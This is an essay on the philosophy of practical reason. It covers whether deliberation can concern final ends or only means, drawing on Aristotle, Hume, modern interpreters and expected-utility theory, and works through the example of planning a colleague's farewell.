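# Deliberation about final ends and means in the philosophy of practical reason

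## Ends, means and what it is to deliberate

Practical reason is the human capacity to settle what to do by thinking about it. Philosophers contrast it with theoretical reason, which deals with what is the case and why. Wondering whether it will rain on Friday is theoretical reasoning, while wondering whether to hold Friday's party indoors is practical, even if both involve looking at the same forecast. Most practical thinking starts from something a person already wants and looks for a way to get it, and few philosophers doubt that people can do this well or badly. The dispute, which goes back to Aristotle, is over whether reasoning can also settle what to aim at. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, one of the main problems of the subject is whether the norms of practical reasoning help people to criticise their ends or bear only on means.

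Deliberation here means reasoning about what to do that aims at a choice. Aristotle uses the term more narrowly. A person who deliberates may still fail to act accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that it would be better to get back to an unfinished paper. Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning ends in an intention or in a belief about what one ought to do, with the intention as a further step. What follows is compatible with either account.

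Deliberation is a kind of reasoning, and so can go well or badly. People often change what they want through boredom, age or advertising, and no one would call that reasoning. The American philosopher Henry Richardson sets out the sceptic's reply in *Specifying ends*, a chapter of his 1994 book on the subject. The sceptic can concede that the idea of deliberating about ends is not contradictory, and still deny that deliberation which changes an end can be rational. The two sides disagree about whether such deliberation can be rational.

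### Ends and means

An end is what an action or plan is for. The end of catching the 8.15, for example, is getting to work. One end can serve another. In *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, Aristotle gave the example of bridle-making, which serves riding, which serves the general's strategy, whose end is victory. He added that the series has to stop somewhere, since if we chose everything for the sake of something else, our desire would be "empty and vain".

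A final end is an end that someone wants for its own sake, whether or not it also serves something further. David Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, shows how it differs from other ends with a single two-mile run. Suppose a woman wakes up wanting to run two miles. If she wants to do it just for the sake of being out there running, the run is a final end. If she runs in order to be healthy, the run is a causal means: it helps to bring health about and is separate from it, as a drug is. But perhaps she runs because she wants some aerobic exercise. The run does not then produce exercise as a later result. It is the exercise, and so it is a constituent means, something that is part of achieving the end, in the way that good talk is part of a good evening. (Schmidtz's own terms are "instrumental end" and "constitutive end". He applies the second both to a part of the thing wanted, as a tie is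 part of a suit, and to a specific way of having the whole of it, as wearing a suit is a way of being well dressed. "Constituent means" covers both.)

Causal and constituent means are open to different criticisms. Whether a drug restores health is a causal question that can be tested in a trial. Whether ten minutes of gentle stretching is aerobic exercise depends on what counts as aerobic exercise, and whether a night of cards would be a good evening depends also on what the person means by that. The same action can be either kind of means, depending on how one describes the end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, a cook chops hazelnuts because she is making a salad. The chopping is part of making the salad, but it is also one of the causes of there later being a salad in the bowl.

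*Rational Deliberation of Ends* (Richardson 1986) defines an ultimate end as one that someone wants only for its own sake. Such an end can be trivial, like humming over the washing-up for no other purpose. Aristotle's candidate was happiness. He wrote that we choose honour and pleasure for themselves but also for the sake of happiness, and that no one chooses happiness for the sake of anything else. In W. D. Ross's translation, happiness is therefore "final without qualification", while honour and pleasure are final to a lesser degree, so "final" can mean different things in different texts.

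Wanting something for its own sake also differs from wanting it for what it is in itself. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen report in *A Distinction in Value* that several philosophers now separate intrinsic value, which depends on a thing's internal properties, from final value, which a thing has if it is valuable as an end. An old letter, for example, might have final value without intrinsic value. Its owner may treasure it for its own sake, with no use for it in mind, because of who wrote it, which is a fact about the letter's history and not its internal properties.

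Something can be both an end and a means. In Plato's *The Republic Book II*, health is among the goods, along with sight and knowledge, that are "desirable not only in themselves, but also for their results", whereas no one would choose the care of the sick except for some result. A career can also be both, as in Schmidtz's example of Kate, who wants to become a surgeon. If she stops caring about prestige, she still has a reason to go on if she also wants the career for itself, but not if she wanted it only for the prestige. Aristotle applied much the same test to honour and pleasure, which he thought we would choose even if nothing came of them. Schmidtz adds that a person's reason for picking an end need not be her reason for pursuing it later. A teenager may choose medicine because she badly wants to settle on something, and later come to love surgery for its own sake.

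Many of the ends people care about most are too vague to act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on practical reason, revised in 2024, gives the examples of wanting a successful career or wanting to be loyal to one's friends when one isn't clear what either requires. Specification makes such an end definite enough to act on by settling what would count as achieving it. Someone who wants to be a better friend, and decides that this means ringing two people every Sunday, has specified the end. The runner who wanted exercise also has to specify her end, by choosing the run or the stationary bicycle, because nobody can exercise in general. Schmidtz lists what might help her choose: which is easier on the knees, which takes less time, and whether the noise of the bicycle will bother the neighbours. If such considerations do not favour either option, the best she can do is pick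 one. The two sides dispute, among other things, whether specifying a weightier end than exercise is ever more than picking.

### The farewell for Maria

Suppose a manager asks a colleague to "organise a good farewell for Maria, who is leaving after twenty years, for at most £600". The colleague considers a dinner for twelve at £45 a head (£540), an office gathering for sixty at £8 a head (£480), and a printed book of letters from people who have worked with Maria (£350). Each fits the budget, but no two fit it together, since even the cheapest pair, the gathering and the book, would cost £830. Nobody could tell from the wording of the request which option would be the good farewell. A compromise, such as the book and a gathering for thirty-one people at £598, would still require somebody to decide which twenty-nine people to leave out.

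Deliberating about a farewell involves at least three easily confused tasks: finding a room, deciding what a good farewell would be, and asking whether to hold one at all.

Finding a room is a matter of causal means, and it mostly involves finding out which places are free on Friday, how many they seat and what they charge. But these facts alone do not settle which room to choose. In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams (1979) remarked that merely discovering that a course of action would bring about an end is not yet practical reasoning, a point he credited to Aurel Kolnai. For Williams, a clear case of practical reasoning is concluding that one has reason to do something because it would be the most convenient, economical or pleasant way of getting what one wants, and that judgment draws on one's other wants. The colleague, for example, prefers the restaurant across the road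 because nobody will need a taxi home.

Deciding what a good farewell would be is a different sort of problem. A traveller can compare two bus routes to the same station by asking which gets there sooner. But whichever the colleague chooses of the dinner, the gathering and the book will be the farewell itself, rather than a means to it. Williams called answers to such problems "constitutive solutions", and his example was deciding what would make for an entertaining evening, granted that one wants entertainment. A colleague who chooses the dinner has taken a good farewell to be a long evening with the people who know Maria best, while one who chooses the gathering has taken it to be thanks from the whole office.

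This decision also has to come before the search for a room, since the dinner needs a table for twelve, the gathering needs space for sixty, and the book needs no room at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that people must specify vague ends more precisely before they can begin to think about which means those ends require. O'Connell (2024) goes further in *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought*, arguing that what counts as a means at all depends on how the agent conceives the end and on her reasons for pursuing it. If that is right, even the search for a room depends more on the choice of end than it seems to.

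Someone might also ask whether to hold a farewell at all, since Maria may dread being the centre of attention, or the company may have laid off ten people that same week. This may still be a question about means, even though it looks like one about whether the end is worth having. If the point of the farewell is to thank Maria, and Maria hates parties, then a party is a poor way to thank her, but the end of thanking her is unchanged. The question is about a final end only if someone wants to thank her for its own sake and asks whether that is worth doing.

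How we classify these tasks matters when one person acts for another. The principal is the person on whose behalf an agent acts, and the agent may be a colleague, a solicitor or an AI system. A subgoal is a goal that the agent adopts in the course of pursuing another, such as booking the restaurant by Tuesday. Mere planning is choosing steps that are justified entirely by an end already settled. Describing the colleague's work as mere planning therefore implies that the manager had already made the choices that count. If the manager had asked for a dinner for twelve at the restaurant across the road on Friday, that description would be about right, and the manager could later complain about little more than a late booking or too large a bill. But the manager asked for a good farewell. If settling on the dinner was a decision about the end, then the colleague decided that forty-eight people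 would not be there, and a manager who glances at the plan and approves it may not notice that this decision was also up for approval. Someone who thinks that reasoning concerns only means can reply that the manager's other wishes, though unspoken, already determined which farewell would do, and that the colleague only had to find them out. On that account the colleague's work was still mere planning, provided that the manager did have wishes that settled the matter.

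### The main positions

Sylvan observes in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* that many philosophers assume fitting means to ends is at least part of practical rationality. They disagree about what else it includes.

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what promotes our ends, not about the ends themselves. Modern writers often shorten this to "deliberation is of means", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* does. Instrumentalists, many of whom look back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, hold that the choice of means can be more or less rational but the ends themselves cannot, as Fehige puts it in *Instrumentalism*. The American pragmatist John Dewey held that people act on ends-in-view, or ends as they now conceive them, and may revise these as they learn what pursuing them involves.

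Kolnai rejected Aristotle's claim that we deliberate about what promotes our ends and not about the ends themselves, and called his 1962 paper "Deliberation is of Ends". In the 1970s, David Wiggins accepted the claim but read "what promotes our ends" broadly enough to include constituent means, so that working out what would count as achieving an end is also deliberation. Richardson defends specificationism, the view that specifying an end is a form of practical reasoning that people can do well or badly. He extends it to ultimate ends, which he thinks a person specifies well by finding the best fit among all her ends. Elijah Millgram (1991), in *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, attacks instrumentalism but grants that it is a natural position to arrive at, since it is hard to see at first what could support a practical conclusion except its serving a goal or desire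 the person already has.

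## Aristotle's claim that we do not deliberate about ends

Aristotle makes the claim in Book 3, chapter 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, while explaining what choice is. Many modern readers have concluded that he cannot have meant it, since people do seem to think about what to aim at, and he wrote the *Ethics* for people who were doing so. A smaller group of scholars read him literally, and they have to explain where ends come from if not from deliberation, and why this does not leave our ends to appetite or luck.

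### The doctor, the orator and the statesman

Aristotle starts from what a sensible person would deliberate about. No one deliberates about the diagonal of a square, the solstices, the rain or the finding of treasure, and no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians, because these things are not in their power. We deliberate about what we can bring about by our own efforts, when the outcome is in some doubt. There is no such doubt about how to write the letters of the alphabet, so we do not deliberate about it. We do deliberate about medicine and making money, and more about navigation than about athletic training, because athletic training was the more exact discipline in Aristotle's day.

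Aristotle says that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, an orator about whether to persuade, or a statesman about whether to produce good government. Each of them assumes the end and considers how to attain it. Translators differ on how far Aristotle extends the point. In the modern version he adds that nobody else deliberates about his end either, while in an older translation of *Book 3* he adds only that no one "in any other profession" does. The Greek is closer to "nor do any of the rest", which allows both readings. The difference matters because being a doctor gives someone a set end, and it is less obvious that being human does. The older translator also writes "means" where the Greek has a looser phrase, "the things toward the ends", which Wiggins later relied on for his broader reading.

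If there are several ways of attaining the end, Aristotle continues, we consider which is easiest and best. If there is only one, we consider how to bring that about, and then how to bring about what it requires, until we come to something we can do ourselves. Price (2016), in *Choice and Action in Aristotle*, gives the example of a generous man who sees someone in need and wants to help. Helping her might mean seeing her home, and seeing her home might begin with offering her an arm. He cannot help until he has thought about how, but he can offer his arm at will, so he stops thinking and acts.

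Aristotle compares this search to the way a geometer analyses a construction. As Grgić explains, the geometer assumes the object she is trying to produce and reasons backwards. Suppose she has to inscribe a square in a circle. She imagines the square already in place. Its diagonals would be diameters of the circle and would cross at right angles. So she could produce the square if she had two perpendicular diameters, which she knows how to draw. The analysis ends there, and she draws one diameter, then the other, and then the four sides. Her first step in drawing is the last one she found in the analysis, and the same is true of someone who acts after deliberating.

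The geometer's analysis does not help her decide whether a square is worth drawing, but she may find that she cannot construct the figure she wants, such as a regular seven-sided figure with ruler and compasses. Similarly, Aristotle writes that if a plan needs money and we cannot get any, we give it up. Price pictures the options as a tree. When one means proves impracticable, the deliberator goes back to the last fork and tries another branch. If no branch leads to anything he can do, or can do acceptably, he has to start again from another end. Price therefore says that the person at first intends the goal only provisionally. On this account, deliberating can lead someone to drop an end even though he has not deliberated about whether it was worth having.

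Deliberation also has to stop somewhere. As it moves toward action, it stops when the deliberator reaches something she can do or a question for the senses, such as whether this is bread or whether it is properly baked. Aristotle adds that if we are always going to deliberate, we will go on without limit. Because this remark directly follows the bread example, it appears to concern small facts of that kind. *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends* (Cammack, 2013) connects it with a passage in the *Metaphysics* about final ends, where Aristotle argues that people who deny any stopping place do away with the good, and with it the possibility of acting intelligently.

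The regress argument about ends starts from the premise that to deliberate about something is to ask how well it serves an end. Anyone who deliberates about an end must therefore be treating it as something that serves a further end. If she deliberates about the further end as well, she needs another beyond that. Either she reaches an end about which she does not deliberate, or she never finishes and never has a settled reason to do anything. The argument depends mostly on its opening premise. Someone who thinks we can reason about an end without measuring it against a further one will reject that premise, and the regress will not start.

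### Wish and choice

Aristotle places deliberation between wish and choice. Wish (*boulēsis*) is a desire for something the person thinks good. Choice (*prohairesis*) is the desire she has once she has deliberated about how to get it, and Aristotle defines it as "deliberate desire of things in our own power". For example, a person wishes to be healthy and chooses to take a walk. Aristotle thinks it would be odd to say that she chooses to be healthy or happy. Cammack's explanation is that a person can only perform actions that should, with luck, make her so. According to Price, the content of a choice therefore consists of what the person will do and what she will do it for.

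Aristotle holds that we deliberate only about what is in our power, and this follows from how deliberation ends. People stop inquiring, he writes, once they have traced the matter back to themselves, and specifically to the ruling part of themselves, which chooses. He compares this to the kings in Homer, who announced to the people what they had chosen. What friends can do for us counts as in our power, since we set them to work. The past does not, so no one chooses to have sacked Troy, as he remarks in the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

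This seems to conflict with Aristotle's statement in the first book that we choose honour and pleasure for themselves as well as for the sake of happiness. Cammack replies that translators have used "choose" for two different verbs. *Prohaireisthai*, the verb that goes with *prohairesis*, means taking one thing before another, so it requires at least two options. Aristotle always uses *haireisthai* when the object is an end. That verb can also mean to desire or pursue something, and it does not require an alternative. If she is right, the first book does not say that we choose ends in the sense of *prohairesis*.

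Choice in Aristotle's sense also covers less than the English word does. He thinks it takes more courage to be fearless in a sudden alarm than in a foreseen danger, because there is no time to prepare. On Price's reading, a soldier who stands his ground in a sudden alarm acts voluntarily, from character and even from a kind of wish, but has not chosen to stand. We would say that he acted for a reason, so in our sense a person can act for a reason without having deliberated. This makes it less surprising that she might have reasons for an end she has never deliberated about.

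### Where ends come from

If deliberation starts from a wish, it matters what makes people wish for the right things. Aristotle's best-known answer, near the end of his discussion of the intellectual virtues, is that virtue makes the goal right and practical wisdom makes right the things that lead to it. He means virtue of character, such as generosity, justice or temperance. Practical wisdom (*phronēsis*, which some translators call prudence) is the intellectual virtue of someone who thinks well about how to live. He makes much the same claim a chapter later.

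Jessica Moss defends the plain reading of this sentence in *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011). Gao (2021), in *Aristotle on the Role of Practical Intellect in Determining the Ends*, reconstructs her argument in three steps. Virtue of character is just a matter of correct habituation, which means long practice in acting and feeling as one should. Only correct habituation determines the correct ends of a virtuous person. Therefore only virtue of character determines them. Moss takes habituation to work on the non-rational part of the soul, so on her account a person does not reason her way to her ends at all. A girl whose parents bring her up to share comes to like sharing, and she starts from there when she deliberates as an adult. An Edinburgh thesis, *Nature of deliberation in Aristotle*, similarly argues that the character we acquire by habituation lets us grasp the moral end, and that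 we deliberate only about means.

Gao objects that habituation cannot be the whole of virtue. Aristotle wanted listeners who already had good habits, and compared them to earth ready for seed. If good habits were enough, these listeners would already have been virtuous and would not have needed his lectures, whose stated purpose was to help them become good. He also held that virtue involves correct reason and does not merely accord with it, as the conduct of someone who always took good advice might. These are good reasons to doubt that habit alone produces full virtue, but not to think that the missing part is deliberation. Gao suggests that people work out what generosity is by induction from generous actions, and by adjusting their general account and their judgments about cases until the two agree. Someone could accept all of this and still hold that nobody deliberates about ends, because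 this kind of thinking is about what generosity is, not about what to do.

Moss accepts one complication, which is that practising the virtues of character cannot give anyone the experience of contemplation, the activity Aristotle ranks highest. She allows that the intellect supplies the ultimate end for people who recognise the contemplative life as the best one. But she thinks it does so by abstracting from something that character has already made to look good.

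Aristotle's statement that virtue makes the goal right need not mean that virtue does so alone. Piñeros Glasscock (2019), in *Reason in Action in Aristotle*, compares it with saying that the amygdala regulates complex emotions such as fear while the hypothalamus regulates more primal ones such as hunger, which does not imply that either works alone. A few lines later, in a sentence built the same way, Aristotle writes that virtue makes the *choice* right, but then says that no choice will be right without practical wisdom. Virtue may therefore also need practical wisdom to make the goal right.

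Piñeros Glasscock also points out that Aristotle was answering a puzzle about what practical wisdom is for, which opens the twelfth chapter of Book 6. We all want to be healthy, but we do not all study medicine, because we can ask a doctor. If practical wisdom only found the means to virtuous ends, we could ask a wise friend in the same way and would need none of our own. Piñeros Glasscock thinks Aristotle's answer is that practical wisdom also governs how a person carries out what she has decided, so that she does the fine thing as something fine, which a friend cannot do for her.

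de Sousa (2024), in *Practical Reason and its role in determining the ends of action*, reaches a position between the two sides. Full virtue, for de Sousa, enables a person to aim at fine ends for their own sakes, but people without it can still aim at fine ends in some other way. This leaves room for the incontinent, people with the right aims who give in to temptation. If only the fully virtuous could aim at the right thing, there would be no such people.

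Cammack takes a different route from Moss. She holds that deliberation, for Aristotle, was one kind of reasoning among several and concerned only practical matters within the deliberator's power. When he describes his own inquiries into happiness, he uses verbs that mean "consider", "examine", "search for" and "define", but never the verb for deliberating. She knows of no one who proposes to deliberate about happiness in other ancient Greek texts either. Aristotle assigns the grasp of ends to *nous*, or intellect, which he associates with theoretical reason. On Cammack's reading, then, he leaves plenty of room for thinking about ends, which she would call philosophy rather than deliberation. Thomas Tuozzo had already defended the literal reading in a 1991 chapter, "Aristotelian Deliberation is Not of Ends", whose title reverses Kolnai's.

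Cammack also argues that Aristotle meant something narrower by an agent's end than modern readers do. Most of the ends he mentions belong to actions and arts, as health is the end of walking and victory the end of military strategy. He attributes very few to human beings themselves, namely happiness (*eudaimonia*, which many translate as "flourishing") and its constituents, such as health, friendship, honour and virtue. To doctors or orators, as such, he attributes only the end of their art. Cammack argues that this is because an end in this sense belongs to a complete thing, and a life is not complete until death, so a person's end has to be what all her actions are for. Buying a dress, one of Kolnai's examples, may be the end of a trip into town, but it is not what the shopper's whole life is for.

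Cammack argues that ends of this sort are not in our power. We cannot help pursuing what seems good to us, and the constituents of happiness seem good to us by nature. Life would be poorer without friendship, and no one decides that it would be. Even a man who pursues wealth without limit has not made it his ultimate end. He has misunderstood the end he shares with everyone else, because vice clouds the intellect that should apprehend it. If so, virtue makes the goal right by letting a person see it properly, whereas for Moss it does so by making the right things attractive.

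Cammack concedes that communities can change the ends of practices, by legislation or by slower changes in language and custom. In her view, a whole community or a body acting for it can deliberate about whether cosmetic surgery counts as medicine, or assisted suicide as treating a patient well, though a single doctor cannot. But a parliament that debates whether assisted suicide is part of medicine is deliberating about what doctors are for. Cammack can say that it does so as a means to the community's flourishing, which it does not debate. Even so, this is much more deliberation about ends than Aristotle's bare statement in the third book suggests.

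On the philosopher Agnes Callard's reading of Aristotle, we do not deliberate about an end because we have to hold it fixed while we deliberate. The deliberator derives an action from the end, as a geometer derives a construction by following rules, whereas many modern accounts treat deliberation as checking whether a proposed action is permissible and whether there is a better one. Someone who draws four lines inside a circle by eye may get something that looks like a square, but she has not constructed one. Similarly, Callard argues, the deliberator wants health or wealth as things that are good for her, and they stop being good for her if she gets them viciously. A man who grows rich by forging a will has something that only looks like what he wanted. His character was supposed to steer him away from that route, so only people of good character can deliberate well.

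### How this differs from Hume

Taken literally, Aristotle's claim can sound like Hume's view that reason serves ends it does not choose. Moss's interpretation comes closest to Hume, because it holds that a non-rational part of the soul provides the end and the intellect finds the way to it. But she also holds that correct habituation gives a person correct ends, so someone with a bad upbringing has the wrong ends even if they are what he wants. An instrumentalist denies that there is any such mistake for reason to find.

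Aristotle's account of good deliberation also separates him from Hume. In chapter 9 of *Book 6*, he considers a vicious man who calculates correctly and gets what he was after. Aristotle writes that the man has deliberated correctly in a sense, but he has gained a great evil, and good deliberation arrives at something good. Reaching the right conclusion on the wrong grounds does not count as good deliberation either. If good deliberation required only fitting means to ends, the vicious man would have deliberated well. On Callard's reading, he has not, because he failed to ensure that what he wanted stayed good for him.

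Cammack goes further and argues that the people who try to rescue Aristotle from Hume make him more Humean. If we chose our ultimate ends, she argues, we could only explain the choice by saying that we wanted them, so the chain of reasons would end in a desire. On her reading, it ends in the nature of human flourishing, which nobody chose and which the intellect can grasp. Her own reading is therefore not Humean, but it is less clear that her opponents' reading has to be. She assumes that a choice of ends with no further end behind it could only be a whim, which defenders of deliberation about ends deny. Some readers will also doubt that nature has settled as much about how to live as her reading requires.

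### The doctor who decided to become a doctor

Aristotle's example is open to an obvious objection. The doctor may not ask herself today whether to heal, but she presumably once asked herself whether to become a doctor, and so deliberated, at least indirectly, about whether to spend her life healing people. Martha Nussbaum and Wiggins, among others, therefore take Aristotle to mean that we do not deliberate about an end while deliberating about how to achieve it, rather than that we never deliberate about ends.

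Cammack answers that this confuses the end of medicine with the student's end in taking it up. Healing is the end of medicine regardless of what any student decides. The student's own end was to flourish, and people would think her a monomaniac if she said that healing was the end of her whole life. She may have expected medicine to bring her knowledge, honour and a decent income, all of which contribute to flourishing. She did not choose healing as a further end, because to her medicine and healing are descriptions of the same thing.

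The geometrical model offers a shorter answer. At eighteen the student held one end fixed, living well, and asked what would lead to it, with medicine as one possibility. Twenty years later she holds healing fixed and asks what will lead to that. She does not deliberate at either time about the end she is reasoning from. Nussbaum and Wiggins say something close to this, but a literal reader will add that at eighteen healing was not yet her end, and that she was not deciding whether to pursue the end she did have.

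Both replies work, but they narrow the claim. A surgeon who has come to love surgery for its own sake has a final end in the modern sense. If she also thinks of surgery as part of living well, then on Aristotle's view she can deliberate about whether to continue, because surgery is also one of the things that lead to happiness. Cammack accepts this and says that the scope of deliberation remains wide. She rules out only deliberation about happiness and its constituents, and about the end of an art while one practises it.

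### What the colleague did for Maria

The manager asked for a good farewell. On the literal reading of Aristotle's claim, the colleague doesn't deliberate about whether to give Maria one, just as a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. She assumes that end and works backwards. A dinner would need a table for twelve, which means booking ahead, and she can ring the restaurant this afternoon. In Aristotle's terms, she wishes for the good farewell and chooses the phone call.

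Cammack would presumably treat the dinner, the gathering and the book as three means to a farewell, just as she treats a trip to the pub, a game of pool and a night in front of the television as three means to an amusing evening. On this view, the colleague who chooses between them is not deciding what the end is, although it looked that way earlier. What a farewell is does not depend on the colleague. Buying a new printer with the £600 would not count as one, whatever she thought a farewell was.

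She still has three options that would all be farewells. Aristotle's test is which is easiest and best. The gathering is easier than the dinner because it is £60 cheaper and nobody has to be left off the list. To judge which is best, she has to consider what the farewell is for, and her character affects that judgment. If she is fond of Maria, she may remember that Maria goes quiet in a crowd, and the dinner will appeal to her before she has reasoned about it. Callard would add that some ways of arranging the dinner would spoil it. If the colleague got a better menu by pressing the trainees for £20 each, the dinner would only look like a good farewell.

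On this view, the colleague who picked the dinner did not take over a decision about the end, though a manager who had wanted the whole office there could accuse her of deliberating badly. Aristotle would consider this a serious complaint, since someone may calculate correctly and still show a fault of character by misjudging the best way to thank a colleague of twenty years.

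## The view that reason serves ends it does not choose

Aristotle would say that a colleague who misjudged Maria's farewell had deliberated badly. An instrumentalist would first ask whether the colleague had got any facts wrong. If not, she and a manager who wanted the whole office there simply want different things, and neither preference is more rational. If she was only trying to please the manager, however, she chose a poor means. Schmidtz quotes Bertrand Russell's blunt statement of the view from 1954, that reason signifies "the choice of the right means to an end that you wish to achieve".

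### Hume on reason and the passions

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that reason alone can never move anyone to act and can never oppose a passion in directing the will. He uses "passion" for any desire or emotion, including quiet ones such as kindness to children.

Hume begins with mathematics. A merchant adds up his account with someone because he wants to settle his debt, and the total shows him how much to pay. If he did not care about the debt, the total would not move him to act. Hume thinks the same is true of reasoning about causes and effects. We can learn by reasoning that one thing leads to another, but if we are indifferent to both, knowing this will not affect what we do. The impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reasoning only directs it.

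Hume argues that if reason cannot move us to act, it cannot restrain us either. Only a contrary impulse can restrain a passion, and if reason could produce such an impulse, it could also move us to act by itself. He concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". In his view, people who think their reason has overcome temptation are mistaken about what happened. When a man stays at home with his children instead of going out to settle a score, a calm passion has outweighed a violent one, and he mistakes the calm passion for reason because it causes so little commotion.

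Hume also argues that passions cannot conflict with the truth, because they do not represent anything. He writes that being angry no more refers to some other object than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. This is hard to accept, since people are usually angry with someone about something, but an instrumentalist does not need this claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday does not drop the intention on finding that she has not yet been shopping, though she would drop a belief that failed to match the facts. Even if a desire represents something, it is not mistaken just because the world does not yet match it.

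For Hume, then, a passion is unreasonable only if a false belief comes with it. We may fear or hope for something that does not exist, or choose means that will not achieve our ends. Someone may want a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, for example, and stop wanting it once he is convinced that it isn't. Hume adds that even here, strictly speaking, the judgment is unreasonable and not the passion. He holds that if a person's beliefs are true, it is not contrary to reason for that person to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or to choose his own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness. The second case shows that Hume is not claiming that reason favours selfishness.

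Hume says the same about preferring what one admits to be one's lesser good, and here many of his modern followers disagree with him. Suppose a man wants to be rid of his toothache, knows that only aspirin will help, has nothing against taking it, and still does not think it advisable to take it. Fehige, who gives this example, remarks that we would suspect the man had worse problems than the toothache. But the man has made no mistake about causes and effects, so it is hard to say what he has got wrong by Hume's test. Instrumentalists therefore need a rule that Hume does not state, that people ought to take the means to their ends. Sylvan notes that it may be wrong to attribute instrumentalism to Hume at all. Millgram, in *Practical Nihilism*, reads him as holding that nothing could count as an argument that you ought to do something.

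### What it takes to have an end

The plausibility of instrumentalism depends on what counts as an end. If an end is anything a person tends to pursue, someone with a nervous habit has a reason to keep it up. Fehige imagines someone who comes home from the shops with an early Rembrandt. If a friend asks whether buying it was wise, "I had a tendency to" would be a bizarre answer, but "I had set my heart on it" would not.

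Fehige therefore ties ends to feeling. Roughly, a person has something as an end if she would be pleased on fully representing it to herself, which means having it vividly in mind and understanding what it is. She need not be thinking about it now. A plumber concentrating on a dripping tap still cares about his children. To deal with misleading cases, Fehige suggests adding that the person should be sober, awake and undistracted, and that the thought should please her more than the thought of the opposite. What she wants need not be pleasure. Someone may be pleased by the thought of flowers growing on her grave, which she will not be there to enjoy. On this account, a thermostat or robot that behaves as if it wanted something but feels nothing has no ends.

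Fehige holds that the rational thing to do is whatever you believe would best fulfil your desires. One of his arguments starts from welfare. Something is good for a person only if it matters to her in some way, so sunshine by itself does nothing for someone wholly indifferent to it. Pleasure clearly matters. But if nothing else did, we would be doing people a favour by connecting them in their sleep to a machine that gave them lifelong pleasure, even if they had refused it beforehand. Fehige also thinks that if a writer struggles to finish her last book before she dies and we then throw away the typescript, we have harmed her, though she will never know. So getting what one wants is also part of welfare. He argues that everyone wants pleasure, in his sense of wanting, and concludes that welfare consists entirely in getting what one wants. Since it is irrational not to do what you believe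 is best for you, it is irrational not to do what you believe would best fulfil your desires.

This does not make rationality selfish, because a person may want above all to help others. But if a woman gives up her career to nurse her brother, and wants to do so more than anything else, Fehige has to say that she did what was best for herself. Many people would say that she gave up some of her own good for his.

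Fehige thinks people can have reason to change their desires. A man who wants cigarettes, or who loves a woman who will never love him back, has good reason to try to want something else, because he would then get more of what he wants. Fehige knows of no other kind of reason for changing a desire. He sees nothing irrational in wanting a saucer of mud, a stock example among philosophers, if the person really wants it and nothing else she wants is at stake. He does not expect people to keep swapping their projects for easier ones, since they would lose friends, skills and enthusiasm each time. But he thinks they should swap when there would be no such losses, and he quotes with approval Epictetus's advice to want events to happen as they do happen.

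This is hard to accept when someone has been brought up to want very little and gets all of it. Fehige considers desires formed in dreary circumstances and says the only reason to change them would be that the person would be better off, which for him means getting more of what she wants. He can add that if a vivid picture of another life would delight her, she already wants that life. If the picture would not delight her, and no other desires would make her better off, he has to say that she has no reason to change her desires.

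Fehige also uses his definition to explain how people can seem to reason their way to a new final end. In an example of Richardson's, a politician plans to win votes by showing off how he helps the homeless. As he thinks it over, he sees how appalling their condition is, the idea of using them disgusts him, and he ends up wanting to help them whether or not he wins. Richardson says that the politician has adopted a new final end by deliberating, whereas Fehige says that he has discovered what his ends are. Fehige asks in what sense someone ever wanted a thing if he would stop wanting it as soon as he took a proper look at it. On his view, people can reason well or badly about their final ends, but only in the way that they can about other facts about themselves. Critics may find it suspicious that, by this definition, the politician already wanted to help before he had thought seriously about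 the homeless.

### Ranking options by expected utility

Decision theorists give instrumentalism a mathematical form. They describe what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number that reflects how strongly she prefers it. The expected utility of an option is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is if she takes that option:

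EU(a) = P(o₁ | a) × U(o₁) + P(o₂ | a) × U(o₂) + …

Here *a* is the option, *o₁*, *o₂* and so on are the possible outcomes, *P* is probability and *U* is utility. The rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility. New information can change the probabilities, and so the ranking of the options, while the utility function stays fixed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this pattern the "standard model" when engineers build AI systems on it.

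Suppose the manager now tells the colleague that all that matters about Maria's farewell is how many people come. The utility of an outcome is then the number of guests. The colleague could book a restaurant, which would bring 30 guests for certain, or she could ask for the large meeting room at the office. If she gets the room, 50 people will come. If she doesn't, it will be too late to book the restaurant, and 10 people will come to the office kitchen instead. She thinks she has an 80% chance of getting the room.

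EU(ask for the room) = 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42

EU(book the restaurant) = 30

She should ask for the room. Getting it is now a subgoal, and she may spend a morning filling in forms and being nice to the person who handles bookings. But she values the room only for the guests it would bring. If *p* is her chance of getting it, asking is worth 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 + 40*p*, which equals 30 when *p* is 50%. If she hears that another team wants the room and lowers her estimate to 40%, asking is worth only 26 guests, so she should drop the subgoal and book the restaurant.

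She may have to drop it even if her chance of getting the room has not changed. If the restaurant opens its terrace and can take 45 people, she should ask for the room only if her chance of getting it is above 87.5%, so 80% is no longer enough. Hume similarly calls his willing of the means to something he wants "only secondary", and says that the means must become indifferent to him once he discovers that they would not produce the effect. If the colleague still wanted the room after booking the restaurant, an instrumentalist would suspect that she was confused or had some other reason for wanting it, such as having told everyone she would get it.

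A cautious colleague might book the 30-seat restaurant even with an 80% chance of getting the room, because she dreads the 20% chance of ten people in a kitchen. Defenders of the formula can say she cares about more than the number of guests. If she rated the kitchen party at −60, asking for the room would be worth only 28. Others think a rational person may give extra weight to avoiding bad outcomes, and so need not maximise expected utility. Either way, she must know how much she minds the kitchen party to use the formula.

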